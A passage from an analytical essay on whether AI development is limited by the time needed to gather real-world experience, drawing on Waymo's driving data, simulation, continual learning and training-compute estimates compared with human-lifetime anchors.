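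The cars also now seem to drive more safely than the average person on the city streets they use. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, with 95% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. That comparison excludes freeways. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) describes an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which covered about 50 million miles driven from 2021 to 2024. The study found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than for human drivers, although the rate in Austin was higher.

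Waymo's cars still can't do everything a human driver does. They stay on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, according to analysts quoted by Quartz (2026). In November 2026, California barred them from freeways because several had driven into active construction zones, and Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). In California, remote staff step in about four times per hundred rides.

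The cost is also still high. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). Investors are more hopeful than in 2023, when Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took a $30 billion valuation as a sign of pessimism.

Waymo's trouble with school buses shows how long a single lesson can take. In late 2025 the company updated its software to stop its self-driving cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Claims Journal reports that about a year later federal investigators were asking whether the update had failed, since most of the violations happened after Waymo said it was in place. Faster chips might have produced the update sooner, but Waymo could fully test it only by sending cars out among real school buses.

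So driving supports the claim that experience in the world can take years to gather, but it is weaker evidence that slow feedback caused most of the delay. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders discuss radiology, where software had done little to replace radiologists by 2023, even though hospitals had plenty of scans. Rare cases, demands for reliability and differences between hospitals held the software back, and similar problems may have delayed self-driving cars. Waymo also started with the learning methods of 2009, and a company starting today with much better ones might not need seventeen years.

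### Practice in a simulator

Byrnes considers the objection in *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*. Suppose a general mind had to spend tens of thousands of hours controlling a real robot, handling ordinary objects and chatting with people, and copies couldn't share the work. Thirty thousand hours would take about three and a half years without a break, even on an infinitely fast computer. Byrnes accepts this but thinks it highly unlikely that a machine would need so much real-world practice. He expects programmers to train it mostly on videos, books and virtual reality, which a computer can run through faster than real time, and to add a comparatively small amount of real practice at the end. He notes that people who have spent their lives in the real world learn to get around in virtual reality very quickly, so a machine trained in virtual reality might adapt to the real world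 just as quickly.

Moving from a virtual world to the real one is probably harder than moving the other way. Virtual worlds are simpler than the real one and designed to be easy for people to use, so a person who puts on a headset has less detail to deal with. A machine that leaves a simulator has to cope with the friction, clutter and odd behaviour that the simulator's designers left out. Still, language models give Byrnes some support, because they learned to write mostly from text that people had written, which is close to the position of the child in the chair.

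Robots have learned some physical skills in simulation. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders mention a DeepMind project that trained a two-legged robot to play football this way. They contrast this with Boston Dynamics, which had spent thirty years getting its robots to walk fairly well, with engineers designing much of the behaviour by hand.

Self-driving cars are robots too, and Waymo's have practised far more in simulators than on roads. *The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) reports billions of virtual miles and nearly 200 million real ones. At an average of 25 miles an hour, the real miles would take about 8 million hours. The virtual miles, at least 2 billion, would take at least 80 million hours, or about 9,000 years of non-stop driving.

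Waymo's newest simulator builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. An engineer can ask for snow on the Golden Gate Bridge or an elephant in the road, and the simulator generates what the car's cameras and laser sensors would record. It can also replay a real drive with a different decision, to test whether the car could safely have gone ahead instead of giving way. Because much of the training video came from outside Waymo, the simulator can generate situations that no Waymo vehicle has encountered.

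Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had anticipated part of this. They note that every large self-driving project uses simulation, but that a simulator is only as good as its model of reality, and a good model of reality is much of what the car has to learn. Genie 3 partly avoids this problem by learning the model from video. But video shows how a scene usually looks, and it is less clear how well the simulator predicts what another driver will do when the car behaves unusually.

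Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks the gap between simulation and the real world will always matter. He and his former student Khurram Javed founded the company Oak Lab to build machines that learn continually from their own experience. In a 2026 interview, Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he says the world is so complex that "any simulation of it is microscopic". A simulation will leave out, for example, the wear in a robot's motors or what the person across the table is thinking.

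The interviewer objected that several newer self-driving companies had trained mainly in simulation, with good results. Javed replied that one should ask how many engineers had built the simulator. They would have trained the car in it, found that the car did worse on real roads, corrected the simulator and started again. If so, each correction still depends on the real world and on people noticing what went wrong. Javed isn't against simulation, but he wants the machine to build its own simulator from experience so that it can correct the errors itself.

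Waymo's cars have entered closed freeway lanes despite billions of miles of simulated driving, so simulation clearly hasn't removed the need for real driving, though it may have greatly reduced it. Dealing with people is probably harder to simulate than driving, but Sutton goes too far in saying that artificial data about other minds cannot be produced. A language model can already play a customer or a colleague well enough for some kinds of practice. However, a learner could become very good at persuading the model and then find that real customers react differently.

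Waymo also mentions that longer simulations take more computation and that their quality is harder to keep stable. It has built a more efficient version of its simulator for longer scenes, such as edging past a car in a narrow lane. These scenes are still very short compared with a construction project or a clinical trial, so for now simulators work best where the real experience is already brief.

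### A thousand bodies

A developer can gather experience faster by sending many robots into the world at once and combining what they learn. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders accept that this would help but point out that it wastes experience. If a hundred robots start with the same bad soufflé recipe, they will all make a bad soufflé before any of them can improve the recipe.

The batch formulas from McCandlish and colleagues give an idea of the trade-off between time and number of attempts. Suppose learning to make a soufflé takes at least 100 attempts, the critical batch size is ten, and each attempt takes an hour. One robot would need 110 soufflés and 110 hours. A hundred robots, sharing their results after each round, would need only 11 rounds and 11 hours but would make 1,100 soufflés. Using ten times as many eggs is reasonable if time matters, but a tenfold increase in attempts would be unacceptable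 if each one were a surgical operation.

A fleet has its biggest advantage with rare events, because no single car could encounter enough of them to learn from. On the streets Waymo uses, human drivers have a crash that causes serious injury about once every 4.8 million miles. Waymo equates its 270 million miles to more than 300 human lifetimes of driving, so 4.8 million miles is over five lifetimes. The California fleet drove 33.3 million miles in the third quarter of 2026, according to Hubbard, so it covers that distance in about 13 days.

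The same fleet shows how much experience machines can use. At 25 miles an hour, 271 million miles takes about 11 million hours, which is about a million times the ten hours of practice that Sutskever says a teenager needs. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the cars could already drive themselves before those miles began and the teenager has spent years learning to see. But it also leaves out the cars' practice in simulation and all the miles driven with a human at the wheel.

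How much time a fleet saves depends on how well the robots can share what they learn. The table is for a hypothetical skill that takes 10,000 hours of real interaction, assuming that the robots work around the clock and the computing takes no time.

| Arrangement | Calendar time | Total robot time |
|---|---|---|
| One body | 417 days | 10,000 hours |
| 1,000 bodies, perfect sharing | 10 hours | 10,000 hours |
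| 1,000 bodies, each hour teaches a tenth as much | 4 days | 100,000 hours |
| 1,000 bodies, a tenth of the hours must come in order | 42 days | 10,000 hours |
| 1,000 bodies, with both problems | 45 days | 91,000 hours |

Poor sharing makes training ten times as expensive but adds only a few days. The thousand hours that must happen one after another add about six weeks, which more robots can't shorten. With 10,000 robots instead of 1,000, the time in the last row would fall by a little over three days.

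Practice also takes longer if it needs people. One robot that can practise only when a teacher or customer is present, for eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would take five years instead of 417 days. A thousand robots would need a thousand people, which could easily be the most expensive part of the training.

### Long projects in short pieces

More bodies don't help much when each result takes years to arrive. If a project lasts two years and the learner has to finish ten, each building on the last, the projects take twenty years. The developer can shorten this only by reducing the horizon length, which is the time before feedback arrives. If a monthly review predicted the final outcome well, the learner could get ten lessons in ten months.

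How well a learner can learn from early results depends on how well they predict the final outcome. A drug that looks promising after a month may still fail in its last trial. A learner trained on monthly results would get better at producing good monthly results, but its drugs might not do better in the last trial. Driving is a weak test of this approach because most mistakes on the road show up within seconds. Self-driving took years despite this quick feedback, so a job with slow feedback and just as many rare situations could take longer.

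An AI could also avoid the wait by learning from records of past projects, whose outcomes are already known. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders imagine collecting these records on a vast scale, with cameras in workplaces or even sensors on workers' bodies. Training on them might produce a "collegiate" AI, one that has not mastered any job but can pick up many of them quickly. They don't know whether this training would work or whether people would agree to be recorded. The records would also cover only the decisions people made and what followed. A learner could read about thousands of failed companies in a day, but to test a new idea for saving such a company, it would have to try the idea and wait for the result.

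Many skills combine slow and quick parts. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders describe a skill as a tree of smaller skills, in which copies of an artificial mind can explore different branches at the same time. The slowest branch then determines how much calendar time the whole skill takes. For a chemist, that branch might be a series of experiments in which each result determines the next experiment, while other copies finish the reading, calculations and safety rules in the first week.

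### Learning after release

Unlike people, most AI models stop learning when they start work, because their parameters stay fixed after release. An assistant may keep notes about a user and read them before it answers, but this doesn't change its parameters. Sutton finds it strange that anyone expects PhD-level expertise from a system that no longer learns. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Javed accepts any amount of training before release and objects only to stopping at that point.

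Developers stop training a network partly because of catastrophic forgetting. A network uses the same parameters for many purposes, so adjusting them all to fit one new example can damage what it already knew. Training on large, mixed batches reduces the problem because no single example has much influence. But a machine in a job has only one stream of experience and meets each situation as it happens.

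Some products keep learning in batches. Javed gives the example of Cursor, a programming tool whose Tab and Composer models change in response to use. As he understands it, the company collects data from thousands or millions of users and then updates the model for everyone. This suits lessons that many users have in common, but not someone who wants to teach their own copy something specific, because everyone else's examples outnumber their few.

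Sutton calls forgetting "totally curable". He would start by giving each parameter its own step size, which controls how much new training can change it, and having the network learn the step sizes too. Most step sizes would be tiny, so the network would keep old knowledge while a few parameters changed quickly. The network would also need new units, because ordinary training begins with random connections and gradually reduces their variety. An algorithm called continual backprop, which Sutton and colleagues published in *Nature*, keeps adding units with random connections, and training then determines which are useful.

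This is still mostly a plan. Sutton hopes combining these ideas will produce much better continual learning within a couple of years. Javed thinks developers would have to train a new model instead of simply adding the ideas to an existing one, because the network has to learn how to learn from the beginning.

A machine that learns on the job must also do the computation for learning there, so inefficient hardware becomes a problem again. Oak Lab aims to build a trillion-parameter mind that runs on 20 watts, like the brain. Javed says this is impossible with current technology because just storing that many parameters in memory would probably use more than 20 watts, but he expects it to become possible in five to ten years.

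Even an excellent continual learner would have to wait for experience. Javed describes people who lose the sense of where their limbs are and at first can't walk. Over two or three years, they learn to walk again by watching their feet. Their recovery is evidence of how adaptable the brain is, as Javed says, but they needed years of practice even though they already had decades of experience.

Learning on the job lets a machine do useful work before it matures. Suppose the robot with one body becomes useful after 2,000 of its 10,000 hours. It can start work after 83 days and earn money during the other 333 days of its education. It matures no sooner, but its owner waits only a fifth as long for a worker. The machine chemists that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect in 2073 could be washing glassware and running routine tests decades earlier. This works best where a beginner's mistakes do little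 harm. Elsewhere, regulators or customers may decide how much practice the machine gets, as California did when it closed its freeways to Waymo.

The slow part of the education may also need to happen only once. Sutton expects people to copy an experienced robot and let the copy continue learning, instead of training each robot from the beginning. Waymo is expanding in roughly this way. In July 2026, it announced that it would soon drive without a person at the wheel in San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver, at first only for employees. By early September, it was opening the service to the public in three of the four cities. The cars had practised in each city with a specialist on board, but they could already drive when they arrived.

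## What the systems trained since 2020 show

Training runs are now large enough to test some of these estimates. Carey (2018) made one of the earliest in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, a guest post on the AI Impacts blog. Carey predicted that if growth continued, the largest runs would, within three and a half years, use as much computation as it takes to simulate a human mind for eighteen years.

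OpenAI had just found that the computation used in the largest experiments doubled every 3.5 months between AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself Go. Carey assumed that the brain performs 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, the median of the estimates AI Impacts had collected and a thousand times Carlsmith's later figure. Eighteen years at 10¹⁸ FLOP/s comes to about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and Carey expected a training run of that size by early 2022.

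Developers came close in 2025, more than three years late. In September 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still that of Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's xAI, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. According to *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a study by the electricity research institute EPRI and Epoch AI, the computation used in leading runs grew about fourfold a year after 2018. Doubling every 3.5 months would have meant elevenfold growth a year. Carey had warned that cost would end the trend, because a private company could spend perhaps $20 billion at most on one experiment. Growth slowed long before spending reached that level. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost $490 million to train.

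Whether the prediction held depends on the estimate of the brain's computing rate. At Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, eighteen years of brain computation takes only 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about twice what OpenAI had used for GPT-3 by 2020. Besides enough computation, Carey's machine would need a learning algorithm as efficient as a person's and similar built-in knowledge and data. AlphaGo Zero had needed about 2.5 million games to overtake its predecessor, or some 300 years at an hour a game, so Carey added a second milestone, a simulated brain running for 300 years. At his estimate of the brain's rate, that takes 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about 18 times the computation used to train Grok 4.

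### Five hundred upbringings in a few months

The table compares leading runs with the lifetime anchor of 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Model | Released | Training FLOP | Human lifetimes of computation | Duration | Peak power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3 × 10²³ | 0.3 | – | – |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 21 | about 3 months | 22 megawatts |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2024 | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 16 | – | – |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | about 2 × 10²⁶ | 200 | 90 to 165 days | 60 to 150 megawatts |
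| Grok 3 | 2025 | 4 × 10²⁶ | 400 | about 80 days | 150 megawatts |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 500 | 50 to 100 days | 150 to 300 megawatts |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | 2026 | under 10²⁶ | under 100 | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | perhaps 10²⁷ | perhaps 1,000 | assumed 100 days | – |

Developers publish few of these numbers, so most are estimates. The total for Claude 3 Opus comes from Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. GPT-4's duration assumes about 24,000 A100 chips working at 40% of their peak speed. Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, which is about 100 days on 100,000 chips or 50 days on 200,000. EPRI notes that nobody outside xAI knows how many chips were running. Grok 3's duration assumes 100,000 chips, each doing as much computation per hour as Grok 4's.

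The last row is the most speculative. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, but not how long training took or how much compute it used. A Blackwell chip is a little over twice as fast as an H100. If OpenAI used its chips as efficiently as xAI did, 100 days of training would amount to about 10²⁷ FLOP.

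The earlier tables assumed an energy ratio, but we can roughly estimate one for Grok 4. Epoch AI estimates that its training took 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, including cooling and supporting hardware such as network switches. That is about 55,000 times the 5.6 megawatt-hours a brain uses in a billion seconds. Since the run did 500 lifetimes of computation, each operation took about 110 times as much energy as in a brain doing 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. On 20 watts, the training would have taken 1.8 million years. With a data centre, xAI did a human lifetime's worth of computation every two and a half to five hours.

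Developers have increased computation mostly by using more chips and power rather than by training for longer, as expected from the throughput limit. EPRI divides the fourfold annual growth in computation by the annual growth in run length (1.26-fold) and chip efficiency (1.4-fold), which leaves power growing about 2.3-fold a year. It projects that a single leading run will draw one to two gigawatts by 2028.

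Training time has grown faster among the largest language models, by about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Epoch AI expects this growth to stop around 2027, when runs reach about nine months, because developers planning longer runs would do better to wait for improved methods and hardware. Its range for that date is August 2025 to September 2029, so the limit may already apply to some developers.

Newer models do not always take more computation, either. Epoch AI concludes that OpenAI used less for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many took far less. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), reports that these include models that had advanced the frontier. Such a model therefore took at most about six times the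 estimate for Claude 3 Opus two years earlier. At the industry's fivefold annual growth, it would have taken 25 times as much.

In *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) adds that the disclosed totals include reinforcement learning after the main training. In the same thread, Vladimir Nesov points out that the word "most" in the disclosure allows for a higher total for the strongest models, and he uses a guess of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Claude Fable 5.0.

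Nesov also thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI probably keep training a model between releases, and that some smaller models may have learned partly from larger ones. If so, one model's training can span several releases, and the total for a small model leaves out the computation spent on the larger model it learned from. None of these totals includes failed experiments. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's spending on computation for research and development was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, many times the cost of a training run like Grok 4's. Training a model takes a few months once the method exists, but finding the method took years.

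### What the newest systems can do

At least one system has done original science that only a handful of people in history have matched. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude, as Understanding AI recounts in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step, and the volunteers who maintain Lean certified it the next day. Alpöge says he guided the approach until Claude outpaced him towards the end, so the proof was joint work. Byrnes's comparison with von Neumann also requires more than mathematics.

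AI systems do less well at paid work, although they are improving fast. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent at the time met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. A freelancer with Fable 5.2's success rate would not keep many clients, but people rarely improve this much in thirteen months.

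Many jobs, unlike freelance projects, have no written brief or definite end. Epoch AI tested six leading models on tasks from its own staff's work, and Kelly Hong of Epoch AI (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none met the standard it sets for an employee. High test scores evidently don't guarantee competent office work, since the six included the two models with the highest scores on Epoch AI's own index of test results. One of them, Fable 5.2, had just set the index's record of 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

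Another measure is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks a model can complete. Astral Codex Ten, drawing on measurements by the research group METR, wrote that models in 2026 could complete tasks that take a person hours and were about to reach tasks that take a day. By the end of the year the strongest models often finished software tasks that would take a person a day or more. Models are also getting faster at using an ordinary computer. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on a test of this work at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at about 75 minutes for its predecessor.

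AI systems are further behind in physical work. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave language models a simulated humanoid body and ten tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 attempts. That is a high rate for a model trained mostly on text, but it is too low for warehouse work, and a simulated body is easier to control than a real one. None of these results comes close to Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's standard of doing nearly all valuable work at human cost.

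It is harder to say whether these systems count as able learners, which is Sutskever's standard. They can take in an unfamiliar codebase during a single task, but most of them keep only their notes when the task ends.

Some people in the industry nevertheless think AI has crossed the threshold or nearly has. PC Gamer quotes Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, announcing in September 2026 that "AGI has arrived". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said more cautiously that Astra, its predecessor or its successor would probably cross most people's threshold, and conceded that everyone has their own definition. Both men have a commercial interest in such claims. The evidence fits a learner that far exceeds any adult in some branches of mathematics but falls short of a reliable junior employee in general office work, so a single date of maturity would mean little.

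### How fast the requirement has fallen

Cotra's forecast put transformative AI in the 2050s, and few forecasters now expect it to take that long. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 review traces most of the error to a single number.

The review uses a comparison by John Crox, who in 2025 checked Tom Davidson's updated version of Cotra's model against data from Epoch AI. Crox compared growth in effective computation, which is the computation available multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it. Cotra expected it to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Over six years, the first rate multiplies effective computation by about 2,200 and the second by about 1.5 million.

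Cotra's forecasts of spending and chip prices were close to what happened, but she underestimated progress in algorithms. She assumed they would improve by 30% a year, and the actual gain was threefold a year. Correcting that alone would raise her expected growth in effective compute from 3.6-fold to about 8.3-fold a year. Much of the remaining gap between her forecast and actual growth comes from longer training runs, which her model did not include.

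Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, which found that by 2019 a network could match AlexNet's accuracy with 44 times less computation than AlexNet had needed in 2012. The requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for a transformative model, because researchers can't directly optimise for a task that no machine performs yet. Her argument was reasonable, but it led her to adjust the rate in the wrong direction. Later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and matching AlexNet had become an easy task with few improvements left to find.

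Cotra said she had spent less time on this part than on any other. The model still gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical forecasts. Marius Hobbhahn, a researcher who reviewed the model two years later, objected that it used single values instead of ranges for quantities such as algorithmic progress. When Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's version, its date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

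The correction means that an estimate of the inefficiency factor for 2020 soon goes out of date. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the computation needed for a fixed level of competence falls to a third each year, and so does the factor. The table starts from two of Cotra's estimates, her median factor of 1,000 and the factor of ten million implied by her median of 10³¹ FLOP for a large network with quick feedback.

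| Annual gain in efficiency | Gain over six years | A factor of 1,000 in 2020 becomes | A factor of 10 million in 2020 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold (Cotra's assumption) | 5 | 200 | 2 million |
| 2-fold (low end of Epoch AI's range) | 64 | 16 | 160,000 |
| 3-fold (Epoch AI's median) | 730 | 1.4 | 14,000 |
| 6-fold (high end of Epoch AI's range) | 47,000 | 0.02 | 200 |

The gains may be even larger if improvements made after the main training run are included. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an informal estimate by Anthropic that methods such as tool use, better prompting and longer reasoning add another threefold improvement each year. Most of those methods date from 2022 or later, so there is little history to extrapolate from. EPRI reports that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from the end of 2024, matched or beat Meta's Llama 3 405B on standard tests with about a tenth of the computation,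 and that its training drew only about 3 megawatts.

We can now test the factor of 1,000. If efficiency tripled each year, the factor would have fallen to about 12 by 2024, so 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP should have been enough to train a transformative model. Anthropic used about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train Claude 3 Opus, which did not transform the economy. Either language models needed a factor much higher than 1,000 to begin with, or efficiency gains on text and standard tests don't fully carry over to everything an adult can do. This supports Cotra's decision to give the lifetime anchor a weight of only 5%. It doesn't rule the anchor out, because her distribution was wide enough that a factor a hundred times higher would not be surprising.

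The higher estimate, 10³¹ FLOP, has not been ruled out. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, Grok 4's training run was equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 methods, around a hundredth of that estimate. Astral Codex Ten argues that the short-feedback version of the forecast is already wrong, because models can do most tasks that take people seconds and AGI has not arrived. But no developer has yet used as much computation as that version calls for, so the absence of AGI is weak evidence against it.

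The review also treats the length of a task as equivalent to Cotra's horizon length, which is the wait for feedback during training, but the two can differ. A model may learn from feedback on short steps and then combine hundreds of them into a day's work. This seems to be roughly what happened. Cotra's central values imply 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP for a horizon of 8.8 hours, about a million times more than Grok 4's training run even after adjusting for better algorithms, yet models now finish software tasks of that length. Software is the most favourable case, because a program can test each piece of code in seconds. For a task like running a company, the need for long horizons in training is as uncertain as it was when Cotra wrote.

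### Can a language model test the estimates?

None of these systems started from nothing. A language model's training text contains the results of thousands of years of human thought, much of it explained step by step. Carey's comparison of two Go programs gives some idea of how much training this can save. AlphaGo, which began by studying 160,000 games between strong human players, needed about a tenth as many games as AlphaGo Zero, which began with only the rules. Human records could save far more in chemistry or law, where a beginner can't learn by playing millions of games alone.

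Qwen3's training text would take a person about 12,000 lifetimes to read. Writing is slower than reading, so if people had written all of it, the thinking behind it would, on a rough calculation, come to well over 10²⁸ FLOP at Carlsmith's rate, more than twenty times the computation used to train Grok 4. A machine that had to discover for itself what the text contains might need some of that computation as well as its own.

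But children don't start from nothing either. Turing's graduate had twenty years of teachers, and the lifetime anchor leaves out the teachers' thinking just as a training total leaves out the writers'. The difference is one of degree, since a child gets a few people's help and a small library, while a model gets most of what people have published. Anyone who trains a machine will do it in a world full of human writing, and the training totals are a fair guide to how much computation it takes there. They are a poor guide to how much a mind would need if it had to find everything out alone.

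Models do more than imitate. Kaplan explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that after pre-training, a model learns to solve science problems and write code through reinforcement learning. By attempting problems whose answers a computer can check, it can surpass the people whose work it learned from.

Byrnes's more basic objection is that language models provide little evidence about a learner that works like a brain. His estimate of 2 × 10²² FLOP, about 1/25,000 of Grok 4's total, was for a learning algorithm that nobody has discovered. He is right that the record of language model training runs can't refute it, because the compute they use doesn't measure what a different algorithm would need. But six years of larger and larger runs haven't supported his estimate either, so anyone who relies on it has to rely on the arguments about neurons.

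His original argument did, however, assume that no other approach would produce transformative AI first. Astral Codex Ten recalls that the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had a similar reason for expecting AI sooner than Cotra did. He thought that either deep learning would succeed quickly, or people would find something better while they waited. The review judges that deep learning is succeeding quickly. As of 2026, it sees no new paradigm and only one real break in the trend since Cotra wrote. That break came around 2024, when developers began letting models reason at length before answering, and the length of the tasks models could complete began to grow faster.

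Language models could then mature by another route, reading far more than any person but learning less from a single experience. The Riemann proof and the rise on the Remote Labor Index are good reasons to take this possibility seriously, but Hong's result is a reason not to conclude that the models have already matured. If their remaining weakness is an inability to keep learning on the job, more training of the same kind may not fix it, and Byrnes's missing algorithm would matter after all.

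MacAskill and Moorhouse's imagined GPT-6 illustrates how a machine could be as capable as a person while learning 100,000 times less efficiently. They supposed that its training took 10²⁹ FLOP, but the real GPT-6 Astra probably took far less. At the rate assumed in the table, Astra's 100,000 chips would need about 25 years to perform that many. If Astra's training run took about 10²⁷ FLOP, and if Astra were as capable as a person, it would be only 1,000 times less efficient at learning.

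A training run of 10²⁹ FLOP may still come soon. It would be 200 times the size of Grok 4's, and a developer would reach it in late 2028 if training compute grows fivefold a year. A gigawatt of Rubin chips would take nearly two years to complete the run at their peak 16-bit speed, or about five months at 8-bit precision. A machine that learned 100,000 times less efficiently than a person could therefore finish training in less than two years.
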